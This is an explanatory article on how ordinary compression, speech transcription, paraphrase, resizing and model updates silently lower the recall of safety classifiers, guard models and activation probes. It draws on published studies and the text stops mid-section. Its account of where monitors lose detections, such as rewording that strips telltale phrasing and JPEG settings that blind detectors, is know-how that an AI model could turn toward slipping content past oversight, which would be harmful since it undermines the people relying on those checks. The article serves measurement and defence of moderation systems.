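# How ordinary compression, transcription, paraphrase and format conversion weaken deployed safety classifiers

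## What is a safety classifier, and when is damage to its input benign?

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm so that a system can block it, flag it or send it to a person. Social platforms run classifiers on posts, pictures, videos and voice chat, and AI companies run them on users' prompts and language models' answers. By the time content reaches the classifier, software has usually compressed it and may also have transcribed, translated, shortened or repackaged it. Each step has an ordinary purpose, such as saving bandwidth, but can make the classifier miss harm that it would have caught in the original.

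Platforms started relying heavily on these models fairly recently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recounts that for years platforms automated moderation mainly with spam filters, keyword lists and hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. In 2017, Facebook still described its use of AI against extremist posts as "fairly recent". Now, industry disclosures cited by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* show about 112 million removals in six months, 93.8% of them without human review.

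### From recording to verdict

Suppose someone on a chat app records a ten-second voice message threatening another user. The phone first encodes the recording with a lossy codec, which saves space by discarding detail that listeners barely notice. The platform often sets the format. WhatsApp's *Audio messages*, a guide for businesses that send messages through the service, requires voice messages to be mono Ogg files encoded with Opus and warns that transcription of other files will fail.

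The moderation system may convert the file a second time. The gaming platform Roblox publishes a voice classifier that takes 16 kHz WAV files and uses one channel. Roblox intends it for clips of up to 15 seconds, and the software that loads the audio cuts off everything after 30 seconds. A threat in the fortieth second of a recording therefore reaches the model only if the operator splits the file first.

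Many systems use a model to convert speech into text, which is called automatic speech recognition (ASR), and classify only the transcript. According to *Audio Moderation*, the documentation of Stream, a company that sells chat and moderation software, the service accepts the upload immediately, transcribes it in the background, checks the transcript against the customer's chosen harm categories, and applies the action attached to any matching rule. This takes seconds or minutes. Music and background noise are checked only where the transcription model finds recognizable words in them.

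The transcript will contain mistakes. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a malicious-speech detector, gives a typical rate of 8 to 12 percent for noisy speech. At 10 percent, the transcript of a twenty-word threat contains two errors on average, and how much they matter depends largely on which words they affect.

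If the text classifier does not cover the speaker's language, the operator may add a translation step here. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The classifier receives only these numbers, so it cannot check a doubtful word against the recording.

The model computes a score from the tokens, commonly between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation model, shows a single frame of a war film that scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The model flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. The score above which the system flags content is called the threshold.

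Choosing what to do about a classifier's output is a separate decision. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and another system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Roblox (2025) blocks offending text within milliseconds but cannot do the same for live speech, so it relies on warnings, time-outs and suspensions. In Stream's pipeline, a flagged voice message enters a review queue, where a moderator can play the audio and read the transcript. If transcription errors lower the score of our threat from 0.8 to 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold, the message never enters that queue.

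### The main kinds of classifier

Voice moderation can work without transcription. Roblox's published model scores audio directly, and the company's internal systems handle 10,000 requests per second at peak, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). Transcription can still affect such a model through its training data. Roblox (2024) described a labelling pipeline that splits recordings at silences, transcribes the pieces and runs a text classifier over them. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that labels made this way cannot fully capture the nuances of voice chat, presumably one reason the company also pays for human labels.

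Image classifiers work from pixels and can cover fewer kinds of content than text classifiers from the same provider. OpenAI's moderation model accepts both text and images, but *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists harassment, hate and advice on illicit acts as text-only categories. A typed insult and a screenshot of it are different inputs to such a model, even though they look almost the same to a reader.

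AI companies also use guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. Some, such as the one described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), score a response while the monitored model is still writing it. This lets the system stop harmful output midway, but the guard has to judge incomplete text.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors, meaning the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed Google's deployment of probes in its Gemini models. They also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe passes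 everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a prompted language model. One such cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Language models can also monitor whole sessions rather than single messages. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI has built a monitor on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to watch the coding agents it uses internally. Within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, the monitor reviews a long log of the agent's tool use and reasoning, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff.

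### Counting the errors

The vocabulary for errors is the same for every kind of classifier, and one table covers most of it. Take 100,000 voice clips, and assume that 1,000 of them are harmful. Roblox reports that its published voice model flags 61% of harmful speech, averaged over the languages spoken on the platform, when the threshold lets it flag 1% of harmless speech. A classifier with those two rates would sort the clips like this:

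| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 98,400 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful clips that the classifier flags, here 610 in 1,000, or 61%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags, here 990 in 99,000, or 1%. Harmless clips still make up more than half of everything flagged because they are so much more common.

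A single recall figure can average over very different conditions. At the same false positive rate of 1%, Roblox's model card gives recall of 67.9% for English, 75.2% for Polish and 29.5% for Czech.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate together, so an operator has to choose which error to tolerate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call these errors under-moderation, which leaves users exposed to abuse, and over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech. They audited five commercial moderation services and asked the providers for better guidance on setting thresholds. Models differ widely in which error they make more often. In *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), Hu tested several language models as moderators on the same benchmark items. One flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones.

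AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC is therefore useful for comparing models but risky for judging a deployed one. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmless items score 0.4 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. AUC is 1 and recall is 100%. If every score then drops by 0.2, the order stays the same and AUC is still 1, but one harmful item now scores 0.5, below the threshold, so recall falls to 50%.

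The same thing happens in real systems. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe, its threshold and the test prompts fixed and replaced the underlying language model. In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. They changed the model rather than the input, but a given shift in scores has the same effect on error rates at a fixed threshold, whatever causes it.

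### When a degradation is benign

Let x be an item and T a transformation that some part of the system, or some user, applies to it before the classifier gets it. T is a benign degradation if it meets two conditions. Nobody applied it to evade detection, and it keeps the true label: content that was harmful before T is still recognizably harmful to a person afterwards, and harmless content is still harmless. With the classifier and the threshold held fixed, the damage is

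loss(T) = recall on x − recall on T(x),

measured on the same harmful items in both versions.

The change in recall is a net figure, because newly caught items offset newly missed ones. A flip is a change of verdict between the original and altered versions of the same item, and a negative flip goes from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Suppose a poor phone line makes the classifier miss 250 of the 610 clips it had caught among the table's 1,000 harmful clips, and catch 40 of the 390 it had missed. Recall falls by 21 percentage points to 40%, but 290 verdicts have flipped, 250 of them negative. Harmless clips can also flip negatively, into false alarms. The loss formula does not count these, so the false positive rate needs its own before-and-after comparison.

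Evasion differs from benign degradation in purpose, which the file itself often does not show. Two people can send the same low-quality copy of a video, one because of a weak connection and the other to try to get past a filter. The purpose matters a lot for measurement because someone trying to evade a classifier looks for the version that scores lowest, whereas a codec processes every file the same way. Benign losses therefore describe the typical case rather than the worst one, although they can affect all the traffic that passes through a given step.

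The definition also excludes changes in what people say. When users adopt new slang or start arguing about a new topic, the classifier may well fail, but there is no cleaner earlier version of the message that it would have classified correctly, so the team needs new labelled examples. A benign degradation always involves a pair, x and T(x), and a team that has kept both can compare the verdicts directly.

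The hardest cases to judge are those where processing removes the harm itself. For example, a screenshot that reveals someone's home address may be resized and recompressed until nobody can read the address. If that blurred copy is the only one in circulation, the harm is gone and a low score is correct. But if the platform blurs only the small copy it sends to the classifier, and users can still open the full-size picture, the address is as exposed as before. The label must therefore be based on the version people can see. When only some viewers can read an image, its true label is uncertain, so any loss measured on such images deserves little trust.

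The same rule applies to transcripts, because the recipient of a voice message hears the recording, not the text. Ye and colleagues describe two ways that relying on transcripts goes wrong in video moderation. The transcript may omit evidence that was in the sound, so the system under-enforces. Or it may keep risky words but lose the tone and pictures that showed they were harmless, so the system over-enforces. In the first case, a better text classifier might not help at all, because the evidence is no longer in its input.

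### Four families of damage

Most benign degradation falls into one of four families, according to what the processing does to the content:

- Lossy compression, together with the resizing that usually goes with it, keeps the medium and discards detail. JPEG pictures, re-encoded videos and phone audio belong here.
- Conversion into text changes the medium. Speech recognition does this to voices and optical character recognition to scanned pages, and rewriting one script in the letters of another raises similar problems.
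- Rewording keeps the meaning, more or less, and replaces the words. Paraphrase, summary and translation all do this. A summary can also cross the boundary just described, for instance by leaving out the quantities that made a set of instructions dangerous.
- Change of format or context leaves the words alone and alters what surrounds them: the same sentence might sit inside a long document, a table or a block of code. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones.

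A single message can pass through several of these. The threat in the voice message went through a codec, then speech recognition and perhaps translation, and a monitor might receive it in the middle of a day's chat log. Such slight damage can cause classifiers to miss many detections because of how they compute their scores.

### Why the failure is silent

Engineers call a failure silent when the software carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. If OpenAI's moderation step cannot finish, the developer gets an error instead of scores. A garbled transcript triggers no error, because the step finishes and returns a low score that looks like any other. An image sent without text gets a score of exactly 0 in text-only categories such as harassment. The response lists the input types behind each score, so a developer who checks that field can tell "not examined" from "harmless". Stream's service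 skips moderation for audio files larger than 25 MB.

Operators also rarely get true labels. Moderators mostly see what the classifier has flagged. The 390 missed clips in the table are mixed in with 98,010 harmless ones, and nobody has a reason to open any of them. Shire and Kim assume the same situation in their study, where the operator sees traffic after an update but gets no new labels. The number of flags on a dashboard can stay steady even when recall drops sharply, because most flags in such traffic come from harmless items.

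## How can a small change in the input cost a classifier most of its detections?

Many harmful items score only a little above the threshold, so a modest fall in their scores turns many detections into misses. The number of new misses depends on how the scores are spread around the threshold and is easy to calculate with a simple model.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's raw scores, before any conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for both harmless and harmful items. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for harmless items and 3.6 for harmful ones. If the operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of harmless items exceed, recall is 90%.

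Now let a processing step lower every harmful score by the same amount and leave the harmless scores alone. Write m for the new mean of the harmful scores, and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

recall = Φ(m − 2.33) and AUC = Φ(m / √2).

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the AUC formula, which follows from the definition of AUC as the probability that a random harmful score minus a random harmless score is above zero. That difference is normal with mean m and standard deviation √2.

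| Fall in harmful scores | Recall | AUC | False positive rate needed to restore recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.97 | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.87 | 37% |

A fall of 1 is no larger than the ordinary difference between two harmful items, yet the classifier loses almost a third of its detections. After a fall of 2 it loses three quarters, although its AUC is still 0.87, which would look respectable in many evaluations.

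AUC changes so little because it compares each harmful item with all the harmless ones, most of which score far below the threshold. A harmful item whose score falls from 3.6 to 1.6 still outscores about 95% of harmless items, so it contributes about 0.95 to the average that gives AUC. But the classifier now misses the item, because the threshold is higher than the scores of 99% of harmless items.

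Recall also falls faster as the decline continues. The first half-point of decline lowers recall by 12 percentage points, the next by 17 and the next by 20, because the middle of the bell curve, where scores are most concentrated, is then crossing the threshold. A small further decline may therefore cause a large loss of recall in a classifier that has so far lost only a little.

If the harmless scores also fall by 1, recall is still 61%, but AUC does not change, as with the uniform drop described earlier. The false positive rate drops to about 0.04%, and lowering the threshold by 1 would restore the original performance. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that a model's scores commonly shift on data from a new source.

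Shire and Kim found a real case close to this uniform fall in scores. When they replaced version 0.1 of the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2 and kept the same probe and threshold, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.05%. If the scores were roughly normal, these rates imply that scores for both harmful and harmless prompts fell by nearly one standard deviation. This was the only one of their 18 main comparisons in which the false positive rate fell by half or more. In ten others it at least doubled and recall rose, so a fixed threshold can end up either missing more harmful prompts or flagging more harmless ones.

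Recall can also fall further than AUC when the operator keeps the false positive rate at 1%. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two language models before and after routine changes. For probes that detect harmful prompts, median AUC fell by 0.024 and median recall at 1% false positives fell by 10 percentage points. The bell-curve model predicts nearly the same drop in recall, from about 48% to 37%, when AUC falls by 0.024 from the probes' median of 0.946. Probes for personal information were one exception. They lost 0.089 of AUC but only 7 points of recall at this setting, probably because they caught few items there to begin with.

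### Why scores fall: fragile cues

Training rewards a classifier for using any cue that separates harmful from harmless examples in the training data. Some of these cues are part of the harm itself, while others only tend to accompany it. If all the training examples are unaltered, training doesn't discourage the classifier from relying on cues that later processing will remove.

A spoken threat might score 3.6, with the word "kill" contributing 2. If speech recognition transcribes it as "call", the score falls to 1.6 and the classifier misses the message, although anyone listening to the recording would still hear the threat. Harmless messages rarely contain "kill", so this kind of mistake barely affects their scores. Damage to cues therefore tends to move harmful scores closer to harmless ones.

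These changes rarely lower every harmful score equally. If the transcript loses the decisive word in half of all threats and keeps it in the rest, the average harmful score falls by 1, as in the table's middle row, but recall is 57% instead of 61%. The classifier catches threats that keep the word as often as before but misses nearly all the others, so users whose speech the transcription software often mishears may get far less protection than the average suggests.

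The best evidence on the role of exact wording comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they flagged only 0% to 43% of prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

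Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same prompts to remove phrasing typical of harmful requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Much of the score had evidently come from that phrasing. GPT-4o reworded only harmless prompts, but the results suggest that an innocent rewording of a harmful prompt could remove the same evidence and lower its score.

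A single word can also trigger a false alarm. The probes in that study flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe questions contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. Tsatsos got more favourable results by training probes on XSTest itself, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. These probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. So a probe can learn more than keywords if keywords don't separate safe from unsafe prompts in its training data.

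A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another test set, OR-Bench. The OR-Bench prompts were new content rather than altered copies of the XSTest prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of ordinary changes such as paraphrase. It does show how much recall can depend on features specific to one set of examples.

An image classifier can rely on fine texture much as a text classifier relies on exact words. Suppose it has learned to recognize wounds partly by small patterns of colour and sheen. Strong JPEG compression smooths out those patterns but leaves the overall shapes, so a person still sees a wound. A classifier that relied more on shape would lose fewer detections under the same compression.

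Position is a less obvious cue. Tsatsos's probes averaged the model's activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt. If an email program adds a signature longer than that, those eight tokens contain none of the request. Language models carry information forward, so the activations over the signature may still reflect the request, but the probes were trained on text without signatures and may not detect it. Averaging over the whole input avoids this problem, though a long harmless passage can then dilute a short harmful one.

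### Why confidence can stay high

One might expect a damaged input to make the classifier hesitate, with scores drifting towards the middle of the scale. A linear classifier shows why this need not happen. It represents an item as a list of numbers z, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant b:

s = w·z + b.

The sigmoid function then converts s into a probability of harm between 0 and 1:

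p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The classifier's confidence is p if it labels the item harmful and 1 − p if it labels the item harmless. Confidence depends only on how far s is from zero. An item with s = 2 has p = 0.88, so the classifier labels it harmful with 88% confidence.

Degrading the input changes z by ε, and so changes the score by w·ε. If that change is −2, the score drops to zero and confidence falls to 50%. If it is −4, the score becomes −2, and the classifier labels the same item harmless with 88% confidence. Confidence is low only for items whose scores end up near the boundary. The formula does not measure whether the input resembles the training data.

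Random disturbance has a similar effect. Suppose damage has replaced the scores with noise that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, accuracy would be 50%, yet about 64% of the verdicts would have more than 80% confidence.

A lost cue can be even harder to spot than noise. If a threat's transcript no longer contains any threatening words, it looks much like the ordinary messages the classifier learned to pass with high confidence. A confident "harmless" verdict may be reasonable given only that transcript.

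### An experiment with drifting embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a safety classifier can fail badly while remaining confident. The classifier reads a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. To simulate a company updating its model but keeping the old classifier, they trained a classifier on one set of embeddings and then altered the test embeddings mathematically, without using actual model updates.

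The texts came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million online comments that crowdworkers had scored for toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues drew 10,000, half of them toxic, and used 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They took embeddings from Qwen-0.6B, which was only pretrained, and Qwen-4B-Instruct, which was also instruction-tuned. Each embedding was the model's representation of the comment's last token, a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers rescaled to length 1. The classifier was logistic regression, the linear model with a sigmoid described above.

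They disturbed the test embeddings in three ways, each with a strength called σ, and rescaled the results to length 1:

- Gaussian drift adds independent random noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σ.
- Directional drift picks one random direction and moves every embedding a distance σ along it.
- Subspace drift mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, with a rotation angle that grows with σ.

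AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on undisturbed embeddings. It fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but was close to 0.5 when σ was above 0.02, up to 0.10. Sahoo and colleagues call this a cliff because nearly all the damage occurs within a narrow range of σ.

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. The paper reports that the classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. At 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. An operator who watched only average confidence would have seen a modest decline, even though the classifier had stopped working.

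Some of these figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper also states that 38.4% of all test items got a confident wrong verdict. With accuracy at 51.7%, errors make up 48.3% of the items, so confident errors should be about 80% of all errors instead of 72%. Most errors were confident under either figure, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

The paper also argues that instruction tuning makes toxic content harder to detect. The two classes overlapped more in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings, where 18.7% of items were closer to the centre of the wrong class, compared with 12.3% for the pretrained model. But the tuned model is also nearly seven times larger, so this comparison can't show that tuning caused the gap.

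### Does one degree of drift destroy a classifier?

In their abstract, Sahoo and colleagues equate σ = 0.02 with about 1 degree of drift. If so, a tiny shift in the embeddings could ruin a classifier, and even slight compression of the input would be a serious concern. The calculation below uses the paper's formulas to check the 1-degree figure, but does not appear in the paper.

Gaussian drift with σ = 0.02 moves each of the embedding's 896 coordinates by only about 0.02, but the combined change has length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The embedding has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. The angle between the old and new embeddings therefore has a tangent of about 0.6, which makes it about 31 degrees. The paper's analysis of signal and noise includes the square of the noise length, 896 × 0.02² = 0.36.

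The same reasoning gives these angles for the three kinds of drift:

| σ | Gaussian | Directional | Subspace |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The figure of "about 1 degree" fits directional drift but is nearly 30 times too low for Gaussian drift. Gaussian noise with a σ of about 0.0006 would turn an embedding by 1 degree, but that is far below the range where the paper finds serious damage. The damage increases sharply between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, as the angle produced by Gaussian drift grows from 17 to 31 degrees.

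It is unclear whether even 31 degrees should reduce a classifier to guessing. The paper attributes the loss to noise in the score becoming comparable to the signal. But it assumes a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, which would push only about 5% of typical items across the decision threshold. The larger loss may occur because the classifier divides each coordinate by its spread in the training data. If the embeddings cluster tightly, that spread is small, and the division magnifies the noise.

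The result for directional drift is harder to explain. This drift moves every embedding the same distance in the same direction, so it adds the same constant to every score. Rescaling to length 1 afterwards changes this only slightly, so the ranking of items, and therefore AUC, should barely change. Accuracy could still fall to 50% if all the scores ended up on one side of the boundary. But the paper reports an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 at the largest σ for all three kinds of drift. Either the experiment did something that the formulas leave out, or the result contains an error. The paper points to public code that could show which, but until someone has traced the cause, the directional result is weak evidence of fragility.

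Sahoo and colleagues write in the appendix that real model updates may behave differently from their simulated drift, and they list the actual size of drift in production updates as a critical unknown. These caveats are in tension with the paper's main text, which suggests that the experiment probably underestimates real-world vulnerability.

### How far do real updates move a model's representations?

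Tsatsos measured shifts in activations of about the size in dispute. In a preliminary run, the activations of models that had received only further reinforcement learning were compared with those of the original models on the same prompts. The average cosine between them was at least 0.9998, which is an angle of about 1 degree or less. This drift barely affected a probe trained on the original model, whose AUC changed by no more than 0.002.

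Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, moved activations much further. Average cosines ranged from 0.96 down to 0.79, or about 16 to 38 degrees. That range includes the 31 degrees at which Sahoo and colleagues' classifier collapsed. Yet in Tsatsos's main experiment, probes trained on four original models had nearly the same AUC when applied unchanged to their distilled successors, with changes of only −0.011 to +0.010.

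The likely reason is that training moves related prompts together, while Gaussian noise pushes each one in its own random direction. A linear probe's score changes only with movement along its weight vector, so even a large movement at right angles to that vector has no effect. Tsatsos also found that distillation turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. With rotation alone, the old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe could find, but they kept 88% to 98%.

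These angles are imprecise because researchers estimate the directions from a limited number of prompts. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) points out that two estimates of the same direction differ by chance, so a reported cosine means little without the size of that sampling error. Tsatsos checked for this error by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, and correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

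Some model updates damage probes more than others. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, lowered median AUC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning through small add-on sets of weights lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The loss also depended heavily on what the probe was trained to detect. Drops of that size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. When Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, because the models still contained the information but the original probes' weights no longer lined up with it.

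*When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning the guard model Granite Guardian on entirely harmless data reduced its refusal rate from 85% to 0%. A standard measure of similarity between its internal representations before and after fine-tuning also fell to zero. Fine-tuning changed the guard model itself rather than its input, and the change was far larger than a 1-degree drift.

The same score formula applies when the input changes instead of the model, so the size of an input change is also a poor guide to how much it weakens detection. Re-encoding a photograph can change nearly every pixel without changing its score, while one wrong word in a transcript can lower a threat's score below the detection threshold.

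## What do compression and resizing do to image and video classifiers?

Compression harms an image classifier mainly when the classifier relies on fine detail. Nudity and violence classifiers detect visible things such as bodies, weapons and blood, which usually survive ordinary compression. But many detectors of AI-generated images rely on faint patterns among neighbouring pixels, which compression can remove.

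### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform converts the 64 brightness values in each block into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. The patterns range from broad gradients across the whole block to fine ones that alternate at almost every pixel. Up to this point the encoder could recover the brightness values almost exactly.

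The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which loses information. The decoder later multiplies that number by the same step. If a coarse coefficient is 190 and its step is 16, dividing gives 11.9, which rounds to 12, and the decoder produces 192. If a fine coefficient is 12 and its step is 30, dividing gives 0.4, which rounds to 0. The pattern that coefficient represented is then missing from the block and can't be recovered from the file.

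The quality setting makes all the steps larger or smaller. If the steps of 16 and 30 belong to quality 50, the scaling formula in libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, gives these results at other settings:

| Quality | Fine step | Fine 5 becomes | Fine 12 becomes | Coarse step | Coarse 190 becomes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 190 |
| 90 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 189 |
| 75 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 192 |
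| 65 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 11 | 187 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 192 |

The coarse coefficient never changes by more than 2%. The fine coefficient, originally 12, nearly doubles at quality 65 and then drops to zero at quality 50. A detector that depends on the exact strength of a fine pattern can therefore fail while the pattern is still there.

Strong compression also adds faint edges every eight pixels, because each block is rounded separately and neighbouring blocks no longer meet smoothly. Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, trained two AI-image detectors to depend less on texture and more on the overall composition of a scene. One detector, PatchCraft, became 18.55 percentage points more accurate than its original version at quality 95, but less accurate than the original at quality 50. The researchers attribute the drop at quality 50 to the block edges, which a detector trained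 on composition could mistake for real structure. That is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

### Resizing, video and screenshots

Shrinking a picture replaces groups of pixels with something close to their average. A row that alternates between brightness 100 and 120 becomes a uniform 110 at half the width, and enlarging it again does not restore the alternation.

Classifiers often shrink images themselves. The detector in *RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224, discarding the outer 23% of the area. If a nudity or violence classifier did the same to a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, a knife 100 pixels long would shrink to about six pixels, and a knife near the edge would be cropped out. Anyone who opened the full-size photograph would still see either knife. For classifiers that look for visible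 objects, resizing may well be a bigger risk than JPEG compression.

Video encoders such as H.264 also transform blocks and round the coefficients, but they store most frames as differences from other frames. A higher constant rate factor (CRF) setting means stronger compression. The classifier may then examine only some of the frames. The AI-video detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) samples two frames per second to save computation. A violence classifier that sampled at this rate could miss a blow lasting a quarter of a second, even in high-quality video.

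A screenshot combines several of these changes. The phone has already scaled the picture to fit the screen, the screenshot includes the buttons and captions around it, and an app may compress the result again when the user shares it. The new 8-by-8 grid rarely lines up with the old one, so the second compression damages different patterns. A lossless file type can also be misleading, because a PNG screenshot of a JPEG keeps the damage from the earlier JPEG compression.

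### Nudity and violence classifiers

Few public tests examine how these classifiers handle ordinary compression, and most research on altered inputs concerns deliberate evasion. Limited access is part of the reason. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) points out that the platforms' own models are proprietary, so independent researchers have to use public models instead. The study tested three public models on collections that included 143 artworks censored by social media, but it examined artistic nudity rather than image quality.

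The nearest thing to a corruption test is a side experiment in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on stopping image generators from producing unwanted content. It added random noise to generated pictures and recorded the confidence of NudeNet, a public nudity detector:

| Noise level | NudeNet confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |

The paper calls this graceful degradation, but it looks less graceful for an operator with a threshold of 0.5, because the average score crosses that threshold soon after the third row. Recall is unknown, since we can't tell from an average how many pictures crossed the threshold. Noise is also a poor substitute for JPEG, because it adds fine detail while JPEG mostly removes it.

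*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including JPEG compression, to photographs of everyday objects, each at five strengths. Running the same procedure on labelled images of nudity and violence would give the missing recall figures. The images would have to be a realistic size, because the 2018 paper found that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict results on larger ones.

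The way JPEG works suggests that a single high-quality compression causes small losses, with larger ones where the harmful object is small, dark or already blurred. This is an inference that has not yet been tested.

### A detector that fails after one compression

The evidence is much better for detectors of AI-generated images. Image generators usually build a picture at low resolution and enlarge it inside the network, which leaves regular relationships between adjacent pixels. The NPR (neighbouring pixel relationships) detector uses these relationships to identify generated images.

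Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, tested NPR and four other detectors on pictures containing a lot of text (posters, charts, receipts, tables and app screenshots). OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had generated 6,109 of the pictures, and the other 5,986 were real. They used the published detectors without retraining and kept the threshold at 0.5. NPR caught 81% of the generated pictures (4,962) and wrongly flagged 3% of the real ones. None of the other four detectors caught more than 17% of the generated pictures.

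They then tested NPR on altered copies of the same pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR's recall was close to zero in all six categories. Shrinking the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels reduced recall only moderately, and a heavy blur made almost no difference.

JPEG compression may hurt NPR as much through the marks it adds as through the traces it removes. Blurring on this scale removes more fine detail than moderate JPEG compression does, so if lost detail alone explained NPR's failure, blur should have hurt it too.

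File format is another possible cause. All the generated pictures were PNG files, while some of the real ones, including the app screenshots and commercial posters, were JPEGs. A detector could do well on such a collection partly by treating signs of JPEG compression as evidence that a picture is real, and it would then pass every generated picture that someone had saved as a JPEG. This can't be the whole story either, because NPR missed nearly all the generated tables even as PNGs. (In the other five categories it must have caught about 97%.)

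So the experiment does not show how much of the original 81% came from real traces of generation. Whatever the cause, a platform that converts uploads to JPEG at about this quality before running NPR will catch almost no generated pictures of this kind.

### When compression seems to help

The format problem can even make compression look beneficial. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited detectors that compute a score from an existing model instead of learning from labelled examples. They used 800 real photographs and 700 generated pictures, 100 from each of seven generators, changing one factor at a time. The main detector passes a picture through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds images, then measures how much the picture changed. Generated pictures tend to change less.

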